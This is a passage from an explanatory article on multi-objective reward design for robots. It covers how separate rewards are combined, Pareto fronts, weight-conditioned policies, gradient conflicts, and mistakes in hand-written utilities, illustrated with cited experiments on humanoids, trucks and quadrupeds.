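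*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scalarised expected return is hard to learn. With the same numbers as before, a robot that estimates it from ten trial days gets 3.8 on average, although the true value is 5. The estimate is too low because ten days rarely split evenly by chance.

The two measures also differ in whether acting at random can help. If the robot serves the same ward every day, the scalarised expected return is 0 whichever ward it picks, but choosing the ward by coin toss each morning raises it to 5. GX-Chen and colleagues note that under the expected scalarised return, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any other.

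### Harm per step, per month and over the long run

A third option is to apply the utility to the rewards at every time step and add up the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so many light bumps are less dangerous than one hard crash with the same total force. A utility applied only to the total force would treat them as equal.

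One problem can involve several timescales. A robot's motor may burn out from a single overload or wear out from years of moderate use. Mertens and colleagues simulated a similar problem with exposure to toxic substances, in which three workers of different skill shared three tasks over a 30-day month. A worker's daily dose depended on skill and the task. One utility function penalised daily doses above about 25, and another penalised monthly totals above about 400.

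With the daily utility alone, the learned schedule kept each worker on the task that suited their skill. With the monthly utility and the expected scalarised return, the workers rotated, and each finished near the monthly limit and sometimes exceeded the daily one. With the scalarised expected return, the schedule protected two workers but heavily overloaded the least skilled one. Combining all three measures made this imbalance worse.

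The schedule that sacrifices one worker probably results less from timescales than from the utility function, which adds up the workers' scores. A worker scores 0.5 at the monthly limit, close to 1 well below it and close to 0 far above it. Three workers at the limit therefore score 1.5 in total, while two well below it and one far above it score nearly 2. With this formula, sacrificing one worker would also score higher under the expected scalarised return, so the rotating schedule may reflect the learning algorithm, which differed for each measure. Even so, a schedule based only on daily doses can't account for a dangerous total.

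### Remembering what the robot has already done

Suppose the hospital robot is sent at random to one of two wards in the morning and makes four deliveries there. In the afternoon it chooses a ward and makes four more. The hospital again cares about the ward that gets fewer deliveries each day, so the robot should go to the ward it missed. Its best action therefore depends on which ward it visited in the morning, even though its position, its battery level and the time are the same either way.

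In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) give an example in which a robot that remembers the morning achieves a utility of 4 every day. A robot that acts only on its present situation picks the wrong ward half the time, so it averages 2.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need this memory because the total return is the reward so far plus the reward still to come, and the robot can maximise the second part without knowing the first. A utility equal to the lower of two totals can't be split this way. For example, deliveries of (4, 0) in the morning and (0, 4) in the afternoon each have a utility of 0, but together they have a utility of 4.

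The usual remedy is to add the running totals to the robot's description of its state. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls the running total a "stock" and updates it after each reward r by the rule

new stock = (old stock + r) / γ

Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps past rewards in proportion to future ones. If γ is 0.9 and the stock starts at zero, four deliveries in the morning count as about 4.4 in the afternoon. The stock is all the robot has to remember about the morning. It doesn't need even the stock if its past totals are always the same when it reaches a given state, as they are when nothing happens by chance.

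Vamplew and Foale note that a robot that acts on its running totals must therefore keep measuring its rewards for as long as it works, whereas a robot with a single ordinary reward no longer needs that reward once it has finished learning. Training a robot to fold clothes or handle liquids can involve motion-capture systems, thermal cameras and accelerometers, which few homes have.

The robot could instead use a learned model to predict its rewards, but an average prediction can mislead it. In the hospital, the model would predict (2, 2) for the morning, halfway between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The robot can't tell from this which ward it missed, so it again averages 2. Suppose it could also choose a slower routine that always gives each ward three deliveries. A robot that can count its deliveries should ignore this option because it can get 4, but one that can't should take the 3. Vamplew and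 Foale therefore recommend training the robot with the predicted rewards if those are all it will have later.

### Goals with different time horizons

A robot may also discount its goals at different rates. Suppose entertaining visitors has a discount factor of 0.9 per step, because visitors soon leave, and keeping the gripper in good condition has a factor of 0.99. If the goals start with equal weights, the weight of the first relative to the second after 20 steps is

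(0.9 / 0.99)²⁰ ≈ 0.15

Discounting goals at different rates can make the robot abandon its own plans. Suppose that at step 20 it can do either a trick worth 1 for the visitors or maintenance worth 0.5 for the gripper. At the start, the trick is worth 0.9²⁰, or 0.12, and the maintenance 0.5 × 0.99²⁰, or 0.41, so the robot plans to do the maintenance. At step 20, neither value is discounted. If the weights are still equal, the trick is worth 1 and the maintenance 0.5, so the robot does the trick.

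In the 2023 paper that applied Harsanyi's theorem to robots, Pitis describes an agent that falls into this trap again and again. At each step it can work or play. Playing earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted returns:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
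| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no combination of such goals can avoid this problem if the rewards depend only on the current state and action. The proof keeps the main premises of Harsanyi's theorem, including Pareto indifference, and requires every goal to affect the robot's preferences. It adds *dynamic consistency*, meaning that the robot's preferences today about tomorrow's actions match its preferences tomorrow. The goals have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and the robot has its own, γ. After one step, the first goal's contribution to the robot's total value is multiplied by γ₁, because the goal discounts at that rate. It must also be multiplied by γ, because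 the robot discounts the whole total. So γ₁ = γ, and by the same reasoning γ₂ = γ. A dynamically consistent robot with fixed weights can therefore only combine goals that share one discount factor.

The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the robot multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. After playing once, its weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the robot starts working as planned. It has to store only one extra number per goal.

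The drawback is that the first day's priorities then govern every later day. Suppose Alice is impatient and Bob is patient. By February, the robot would give almost no weight to Alice's wishes compared with Bob's, although she cares as much about February as she once did about January. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the current weights gradually replace the old ones. In a version of the example where the agent comes to value occasional play, an agent that ignores its old weights plays for five steps and then at every tenth step. If the old weights fade by a tenth per step, it plays once, works for 14 steps, and then plays at every tenth step. Judged by the agent's priorities at the first step, the first schedule is worth 2.635 and the second 3.105. Keeping the old weights in full would be worth 3.200, but the agent would never play again.

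A designer can avoid this by giving every goal the same discount factor. That is often reasonable for a single robot's battery, apple and gripper goals, since designers sometimes choose discount factors just to make learning easier. It is harder to justify when the discount factors reflect what Alice and Bob want.

### The dispute over a single reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one number received over time. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough* (2021) and argued that maximising reward could account for intelligence. They thought a single reward could represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also expected a solution to the general problem of maximising a single reward to cover special cases, such as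 learning with several objectives.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a list of rewards is the general case, and a single reward is a list with one entry. They object that some reasonable compromises are not optimal under any weighted sum, and that no single number can represent the strict priority of one goal over another. They also argue that animals have many objectives on different timescales. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days, so they doubt that one signal could combine the two.

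Silver and colleagues suggested that an agent with one reward could develop several internal goals by itself. Evolution is a precedent, since it selects only for reproduction but has produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this could happen, but think building the goals in is more practical. They add that separate rewards make an agent's trade-offs easier to explain and change.

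A robot can have those practical advantages and still rank its options by one number. Vamplew and colleagues themselves assume that the agent maximises a utility function, which usually turns its list of returns into a single number. Hamidi and Deacon criticise the reward hypothesis in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), but they agree that having many drives doesn't refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, and weights that change with circumstances can be included in the state.

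The harder question is which rankings of behaviour a robot can get by adding up rewards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour in the same way. On this view, critics of the reward hypothesis have to find a sensible ranking that no reward function can express.

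### Five conditions for a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences can be expressed by a *Markov reward*, a reward that depends only on the latest step. The preferences are between histories, or between gambles on histories, and the discount factor may vary from step to step. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions, the first four of which are those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The proof is machine-checked in the Lean language.

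| Condition | Meaning | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | An owner who can't compare privacy with safety |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go round in a circle | Preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better | A limit on the average number of close calls |
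| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst of three options is as good as the middle one | Strict priority for safety |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories scales the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step | The lower of two wards' deliveries in a day |

The delivery example violates the last condition because the robot prefers to spend the afternoon in whichever of the two wards it did not work in that morning.

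*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that Markov reward functions can't express some tasks. Suppose a robot spends equal time in two corridors and should either keep left in both or keep right in both. The combined rewards for left-left and right-right equal those for left-right and right-left, so the two good policies can't both score higher than the two bad ones.

Giving the robot memory solves both problems. Bowling and colleagues show that if preferences meet the first four conditions, a single reward still exists, though it may depend on the whole history. Each step's reward is how much it raises the utility of the history so far. If the robot has made four deliveries to the first ward and none to the second, four to the second raise the lower total from 0 to 4 and earn a total reward of 4, while four more to the first earn nothing. With the running totals in its state,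 the robot can learn from this reward by ordinary methods. So Silver and his co-authors were right that one number is enough for goals like this, provided the robot remembers the relevant history.

### Goals that no reward can express

Memory doesn't help with goals that break independence. Suppose a robot may have at most 0.25 close calls per day on average. If it works slowly, it fetches 4 apples a day with no close calls. If it works fast, it fetches 10 apples with 0.5 close calls. Working slowly is better because working fast breaks the limit. Suppose each option is then mixed with a 50% chance of working slowly. The slow option still brings 4 apples, but the mixture of fast and slow brings an average of 7 apples with 0.25 close calls, which meets the limit, so the mixture is better. The expected total of any reward is linear in such mixtures, so it can't reverse a preference in this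 way.

With a penalty of 12 apples per close call, working fast scores 10 − 6, or 4, the same as working slowly. Any mixture of the two also scores 4, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to keep to the limit instead of working fast every day.

The scalarised expected return can break independence too. Whether the robot serves only the first ward or only the second, the lower of the two wards' averages is 0. Mixing each plan equally with serving the first ward leaves the first plan at 0 but raises the second to 5. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) study a wide class of such goals, including imitating an expert and visiting many different states, in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They note that no fixed reward can generally represent these goals and that the best policy may have to act at random. Their algorithms recalculate the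 reward as the policy changes, much as a Lagrange multiplier adjusts a penalty.

Bowling and colleagues defend independence with an example. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. This is persuasive for a single toss, where only one outcome will happen, but less so for a limit on daily averages, because over a year the robot works fast on some days and slowly on others. One solution is to treat the whole year as a single run and apply the utility to its totals. The preferences can then satisfy independence, and a single reward works again if the robot keeps running totals for the year.

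Hamidi and Deacon think biological goals violate the independence axiom because the body has lethal limits. An animal tries to satisfy each drive well enough rather than maximise it, for example by gathering food while keeping its risk below a limit. They also reject the completeness axiom for the broader goal of survival, because evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers and there is no fact about which is better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that people can't compare or measure on a common scale. A robot still has to act when its owner finds two goals incomparable. It could ask the owner, but an ordinary reward function doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones.

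### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a stricter conclusion because they require a reward to rank all of the robot's policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They prove that, if the robot's states and discount factor stay the same, one reward can replace several only if the robot's goal is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of their expected returns. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes giving one reward strict priority over another, maximising the lowest of several expected returns, maximising the number of thresholds met, and maximising one return once another is high enough.

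Skalse and Abate argue that a reward has to rank the imperfect policies a robot finds as well as identify the best one, because robots in complex environments rarely find the best policy. If only the best policy mattered, the designer could reward the robot for doing what that policy would do, as long as the policy isn't random and depends only on the current state. But the designer would need to know the best policy already, which would leave the robot little to learn.

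Skalse and Abate also question whether one reward can express attitudes to risk. A cautious owner might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this preference with a concave function of the total. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no second Markov reward has a total that equals such a function of the first reward's total in every possible history. The problem is again memory, because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the robot has already received. Silver and his co-authors' claim about risk therefore holds only if the robot's state includes that amount.

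Their last class of goals concerns what a robot *could* do. An owner might say, "Always be able to get back to the charger." The robot must then avoid any place it couldn't get back from, even if it never needs to return. For any one house, a designer can write a reward for this by listing the places that allow a return. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward of the usual kind expresses such a goal in every environment, and a purpose, as Baldassarre and colleagues define it, is supposed to apply in houses the designer has never seen. The designer could include "can reach the charger" in the encoding space, but then the encoding function has to compute which places allow a return in each new house.

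## Keeping the goals separate until a trade-off is chosen

Designers usually find a reward for several goals by trial and error. They pick bonuses and penalties, train the robot, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* argues that this search is half blind, because designers see only the policies that their guesses produce. For example, one research group used a single reward to train a controller that engages a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, and got acceptable results. A later group tried several utility functions on the same task and found better controllers.

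Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate, so someone can choose a trade-off after seeing what the robot is able to achieve.

### What weighted sums miss

Researchers call the robot's list of rewards at each step a *reward vector*. The value of a policy is also a list, with the expected return on each goal:

V = (V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ)

If one policy is better for the apples and another is better for the battery, ranking them requires further information. But if a policy is at least as good as another on every goal and better on at least one, it *Pareto-dominates* the other and is preferable without choosing any weights. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

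A weighted sum may never select some of these policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* illustrates this with mining equipment that can go to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. Suppose the returns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None of these dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on the first mineral and 1 − w on the second, the totals are

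w, 1 − w and 0.4

The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the mixed site is never chosen. As the designer raises w past 0.5, the equipment moves straight from one specialised site to the other. But the owner may well prefer the mixed site, because it keeps customers for both minerals supplied. If that site returned (0.6, 0.6), it would be chosen for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that includes an optimal policy for every choice of weights. Here it needs to include only the two specialised sites. The set is usually smaller than the Pareto front and easier to compute, but it is enough only for users whose preferences can be expressed as a weighted sum.

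Other formulas can select the mixed site. *Chebyshev scalarisation* picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 0.5 at each specialised site and 0.3 at the mixed site.

### Mixing policies at random

The owner could also toss a coin each morning to choose between the specialised sites. The average return is then (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* shows that, in general, mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set can match or beat every other policy if the user cares about average returns and accepts random choices. The mixture has to use neighbouring policies. If there were another site with a return of (0.7, 0.7), a coin toss between the two specialised sites would be worse than going to that site every day.

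Instead of tossing a coin, a robot can often follow a fixed schedule. Suppose it has two goals and three actions, which give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at each step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Always choosing the third action gives a return of (10, 10), while alternating between the first two, starting with the first, gives about (15.8, 14.2). The robot only has to keep track of which action comes next.

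As with the hospital's two wards, a coin toss is no substitute if the outcome of a single day matters. Some random choices are also unacceptable in themselves. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* suggests that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* rules out any dam-control policy that might empty the reservoir onto a town, however good its other outcomes.

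### A test of three methods

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much of a front different methods find. In their first task, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures take more steps to reach. The front has ten solutions and bends inwards, like the one in the mining example. They trained a simple learning algorithm with 11 different pairs of weights, once with a weighted sum and once with Chebyshev scalarisation. They compared both methods with Pareto Q-learning, which learns many undominated policies in a single run and needs no weights.

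The second task was Four-Room, where an agent collects three types of object on its way to an exit. Nobody knows its true front. The table shows averages over ten trials:

| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | True front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine: solutions found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Submarine: hypervolume | 777.7 | 779.3 | 801.8 | 801.8 |
| Four-Room: solutions found | 12 | 9 | Not tested | Unknown |
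| Four-Room: hypervolume | 71.4 | 49.0 | Not tested | Unknown |

*Hypervolume* is the size of the region of scores that the solutions match or beat, measured from a poor reference point. It can be high even when the solutions give a user little choice. In the submarine problem, the weighted sum found only the nearest treasure and the most distant one, yet reached 97 per cent of the maximum hypervolume. A user who wanted anything in between would have had no solution to choose.

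The weighted sum performed as the theory predicts, but Chebyshev scalarisation should have done better, since it can in principle favour solutions on an inward-bending front. It probably fell short because the algorithm doesn't take into account the steps the submarine has already used, which is also a problem for other curved utilities. In Four-Room, the weighted sum found more solutions than Chebyshev scalarisation (14 versus 11 in the paper's text, but 12 versus 9 in its table).

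Shah and Jeewa conclude that researchers should move towards methods that learn many policies at once. Their submarine results support this, but Pareto Q-learning stores its estimates in a table with an entry for every state and action. Four-Room was already too large for this method, and a walking robot would need a far larger table.

### One policy with adjustable weights

For larger problems, researchers often train a single neural network that takes the weights as an input. A typical training procedure works like this:

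1. The program draws weights at random, such as 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for energy.
2. The policy network receives these weights along with the robot's observations, and chooses actions.
3. A second network, the *critic*, estimates the return on each goal separately. The program uses these estimates to calculate how much better or worse than expected each action turned out for each goal.
4. The program combines these results using the weights from step 1, and makes actions with a high total more likely when the network receives similar weights.
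5. It repeats the process with new weights.

After training, a user can change the weights and the robot's behaviour changes immediately, without further learning.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PCHC*, trained a humanoid robot this way to recover from falls. The weights set the balance between saving energy and withstanding disturbances. Other rewards, which keep the robot's movements stable, always counted in full, so no choice of weights could switch them off. The researchers compared the robot with HoST, an earlier method with a fixed trade-off:

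| Weights on energy and robustness | Average energy (joules) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 481 | 68% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 583 | 92% |
| 0 and 1 | 666 | 97% |
| HoST | 550 | 69% |

With equal weights, the new policy used less energy than HoST and succeeded more often, so flexibility didn't reduce performance here. In a similar experiment, *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) tested 21 pairs of weights on a humanoid that had to follow movement commands but also yield to outside forces. The balance between these goals shifted smoothly as the weights changed, and the robot never fell. *AMOR* (2025), which works with characters and robots that imitate recorded motions, also trains a second policy to adjust the weights over time.

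Training on many weights can interfere with other parts of the process. Designers often move a robot to harder terrain when it walks far enough and to easier terrain when it doesn't. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this rule fails for a four-legged robot carrying loose loads. If the weights favour protecting the load, the robot should move cautiously and cover less ground, but the rule treats the shorter distance as poor progress and moves the robot to easier terrain.

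These policies also miss the trade-offs that a weighted sum misses, so even a network that learned the mining task perfectly would never send the equipment to the mixed site.

### A truck that balances time and energy

Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated 44-tonne electric truck on three kilometres of motorway. The truck could change its target speed, its following distance or its lane. Its reward vector had three parts, all in euros:

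- Safety: 4.41 for reaching the destination and −1,000 for a collision.
- Time: the driver's pay, at 50 euros an hour.
- Energy: electricity, at 0.50 euros per kilowatt-hour.

A separate filter blocked lane changes that would leave too little room. The researchers also chose the training weights more efficiently than by random drawing. In the mining example, the best site changes at w = 0.5, and the best available total is lowest there, so a new policy could improve the total most at that point. The algorithm finds such points and estimates which one offers the largest improvement. It trains with the weights at that point about half the time and with weights that were useful earlier the other half.

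After a million training steps, the researchers tried 500 sets of weights, with five trips for each. They discarded every policy that had a collision and kept those that no other policy beat on both driver and energy costs:

| Traffic | Policies kept | Always arrived | Average speed (m/s) | Energy cost (€) | Driver cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 19.0 to 23.0 | 1.63 to 2.35 | 2.20 to 1.80 |
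| Medium | 22 | 11 | 19.4 to 22.1 | 1.78 to 2.16 | 2.15 to 1.85 |
| High | 17 | 5 | 18.4 to 20.5 | 1.63 to 1.84 | 2.17 to 1.95 |

The speeds and costs are for the policies that always arrived. Among these, faster trips generally cost less for the driver and more for electricity. The cheapest trip without traffic cost 3.74 euros, close to the 3.68 euros that the researchers calculated for the best constant speed, 24 metres per second. Their method did much better than a version that used an older learning algorithm.

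Some policies on these fronts are useless, however. Six of them drove at around 2 metres per second or less and covered under 400 metres before time ran out. They stayed on the front because no other policy used less electricity, but being undominated on two costs is little reason to choose a policy if the truck never delivers its load.

Five trips without a collision are also weak evidence of safety. A policy that crashed on one trip in ten would have a 59 per cent chance of completing five trips safely. With 500 sets of weights, some dangerous policies could pass by luck.

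Because all the rewards are in euros, a haulage firm that cares only about money could add them up and train one policy. Adjustable weights become useful when prices change. Under the study's cost formulas, doubling the price of electricity would lower the best constant speed from 24 to about 19 metres per second, and the trained policy already covers speeds close to that. The trip would use only about 16 per cent less energy, so a designer couldn't halve energy use by doubling its weight.

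### Choosing from visible outcomes

A front doesn't tell the robot which policy to use, so somebody still has to choose one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* accepts that this choice means applying a utility function, if only in the chooser's head, but argues that people find it much easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs.

A user who had to pick the humanoid's weights in advance might say that energy and robustness were equally important, and get a robot that fails about one time in four. The table shows that raising the weight on robustness from 0.5 to 0.75 uses 65 more joules and brings 16 more successes in every 100 attempts. Raising it from 0.75 to 1 uses another 83 joules and brings fewer than five more successes. Many people would stop at 0.75, but they couldn't have known to do so from the weights alone. The members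 of a committee could also agree on a row of the table for different reasons.

Looking at outcomes can also reveal a goal that the designer left out. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* gives the example of a traffic controller that treats pollution across a city as a single goal. A map of the results might show high pollution around a school, a good reason to make pollution there a separate goal.

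Separate scores also make mistakes easier to diagnose. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. If it has only one score, it can report that swerving would have lowered its expected return by 3.451, which explains little. With separate scores, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then decide whether the robot overestimated that risk or gave it too much weight.

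The argument for visible outcomes is convincing for trade-offs that last for weeks, but less so for those a robot faces every few minutes, when it has no time to show anyone a table. The outcomes also have to come from the conditions in which the robot will work. A truck operator who chose a policy from the front computed for empty roads could be disappointed with it in heavy traffic.

### The cost of more goals

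Each additional goal makes the front harder to compute and harder to read. The table shows how many sets of weights there are in steps of 0.1. It also shows how many out of 1,000 policies would be undominated on average if their scores were random and independent:

| Goals | Sets of weights | Undominated policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 7 |
| 3 | 66 | 29 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 157 |

Shah and Jeewa used 64 sets of weights for their three-goal task, and many of them led to the same solutions or to none. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* mentions an analysis of military purchasing with about 17 goals for a single tank, which would require more than five million sets.

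A network that takes weights as an input doesn't need a separate training run for each set of weights, but it still has to learn how to behave across all of them. The humanoid had two adjustable goals and the truck had three. Designers can keep the number small by grouping rewards, as the payload study did when it sorted them into movement and protecting the load. They can also skip policies they know the user would reject, such as those with a success rate below 90 per cent if that is the user's minimum.

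Grouping doesn't help when a user adds a goal for a new mission. A network trained with weights for four goals has no input for a fifth, so the user has to wait while the robot retrains.

### When goals pull learning in opposite directions

Even if everyone accepts the weights, a robot may learn badly from the weighted sum. A neural network learns by making small changes to its parameters. Each goal has a *gradient*, the direction of change that improves that goal fastest. The gradients of two goals conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, because a small step along either gradient then makes the other goal worse.

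Take a network with only two parameters. Suppose the task improves fastest in the direction t = (1, 0) and energy use improves fastest in the direction e = (−1, 2). Their sum is (0, 2), so the robot saves energy but makes no progress on the task. The remedy is to remove the part of e that points against t:

e′ = e − (e·t / t·t) t

Here e·t is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. It is negative when the gradients conflict. In this example it is −1, so e′ = (0, 2) and the new step is t + e′ = (1, 2). The task now improves at its full rate, and energy use improves at three quarters of its previous rate. Null-space control uses the same operation to protect a robot arm's main task, but applies it to joint movements instead of changes to a network.

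This procedure also changes the trade-off. At the best compromise for a weighted sum, the gradients cancel, so e = −t. The projection then removes all of e and leaves t unchanged, so the robot moves away from the compromise towards better task performance. Protecting the task in this way therefore gives it priority, whatever the weights were.

### Two experiments with conflicting gradients

In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) used such a priority to separate a robot's task from penalties that make its movements smooth or realistic. When a penalty's gradient conflicted with the task's, they projected only the penalty's gradient, but when two task rewards conflicted, they treated both alike. They compared the method with standard training on 13 simulated tasks, such as walking over rough ground and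 turning a cube in a robot hand, and ran each task ten times.

The method scored higher on ten of the 13 tasks, and its average gain across all 13 was 4.6 per cent. Most of that gain came from two humanoid tasks, which improved by 19 and 34 per cent. The other 11 tasks improved by about 0.6 per cent on average, and the method did significantly worse on one of them, which involved a four-legged robot on rough ground. Gains tended to be larger where more gradients conflicted, which fits the researchers' explanation.

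Munn and colleagues then gave two humanoid tasks extra goals, such as a certain stride length or hip height. The average gain was 80 per cent for running but only 2.6 per cent for throwing. Without the priority for task rewards, the gain for running fell to about 30 per cent, and throwing became 65 per cent worse than with standard training. On the original 13 tasks, however, the version without priorities did as well as the version with them. Designers had already tuned those rewards carefully, so the priority probably helps most where nobody has tuned the rewards.

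Training took up to 54 per cent longer, mostly for tasks with many rewards. Ten rewards form 45 pairs that might conflict, and 20 rewards form 190. The researchers note that the method doesn't guarantee a policy on the Pareto front.

*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (Peri, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to save energy without tuning a penalty for each task. An energy penalty with a weight of 0.1 worked for a simulated dog that had to walk, but when the dog had to run, the same weight made it crawl instead. The method always projects the energy gradient to be at right angles to the task gradient, even if the two don't conflict. It also shortens the energy step if it is longer than the task step, because a step at right angles leaves the task unaffected only if it is small.

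On ten simulated tasks with dogs, four-legged robots and humanoids, the method used 64 per cent less energy than training without the energy term, with similar task performance. The researchers measured energy as the total turning force of the motors. They also tried a version that projected the energy gradient only when it conflicted with the task and didn't limit the gradient's length. On all four humanoid tasks, this version reduced energy use so much that the humanoid fell over.

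Munn and colleagues also projected gradients only when they conflicted, and their results seem to contradict this one. But designers had already chosen weights for the penalties in their tasks, whereas the energy gradient here was applied at full size. Projection changes a gradient's direction, but its length still has to be controlled by other means.

Peri and colleagues compared their method on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with the manufacturer's controller and with a penalty weight they had tuned by hand. When walking, the robot drew about 20 per cent less current with their method than with the tuned penalty, and about 13 per cent less than with the manufacturer's controller, although the measurements varied a good deal. When standing, it drew slightly more with their method than with the tuned penalty.

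These robots also had a reward for moving like the manufacturer's controller. In earlier attempts without it, one policy had the robot raise its body as high as possible to reduce the force on its motors, then take short, rapid steps to keep up its speed. Another had the robot walk on two legs and drag the other two.

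## How hand-written combined utilities go wrong

The four-legged robot that dragged two of its legs was doing what its reward encouraged, and the researchers had to add another term to stop the dragging. Several kinds of mistake can remain after this trial and error, and each needs a different fix.

### A goal left out

A robot has no reason to protect anything that its utility function omits. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that matter in a car journey, including progress, collisions, fuel, the law and the passengers' experience. A car whose reward covers progress but not passengers' comfort may accelerate and brake too hard.

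An omission can also change how the robot chooses between the remaining goals. Suppose a robot is putting away shopping, and its user values having the milk in the fridge at 3, the eggs at 2 and the butter at 2. The robot has time to put away either the milk alone or the eggs and butter together. It should choose the eggs and butter, which are worth 4 in total. But if the designer leaves out the butter to keep the formula simple, that plan scores only 2, so the robot puts away the milk. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* shows that natural-looking simplifications of a reward often allow problems of this kind.

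*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a simulated care robot that had to scratch a patient's itch. The robot scored well on the benchmark's standard reward but poorly on a separate reward for the patient's preferences. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

The day-and-night scenario from Baldassarre and colleagues also starts with an omission. The user at first asks only for daytime visits, so the robot gets neither a reward nor a penalty for visiting at night. After seeing the robot visit a sleeping person, the user adds a penalty for night visits and a second purpose, recharging at night.

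### The same outcome counted twice

In that scenario, a daytime visit earns the robot 1 point for its social need, because the person smiles, and another point for its mission. Recharging at night also counts towards both the energy need and the user's new purpose.

Suppose the user wants the robot to leave for the charger when its battery falls below 40 per cent. Recharging scores 1 minus the battery level, so the user sets the mission's utility at 0.6. But the smile adds 1, bringing the visit's total to 1.6. Recharging never scores more than 1, so a robot that compares the two immediate scores stays until its battery is flat.

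Adding the two scores is a mistake only if both utilities stand for the same benefit. If a museum wants its robot to visit people and separately cares whether they enjoy the visit, adding the scores is right. One way to check is to ask whether the user would still have chosen 0.6 knowing that smiles also earn a point.

Sometimes two terms overlap only partly. Knox and colleagues describe a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both include collision damage to the car, but only the collision penalty covers injuries and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, then deleting the repairs part because the repair penalty already includes it.

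### A wrong rate of exchange

When the robot in the day-and-night scenario visits the sleeper and then recharges, the penalty and the point for recharging give it a mission score of

−10 + 1 = −9

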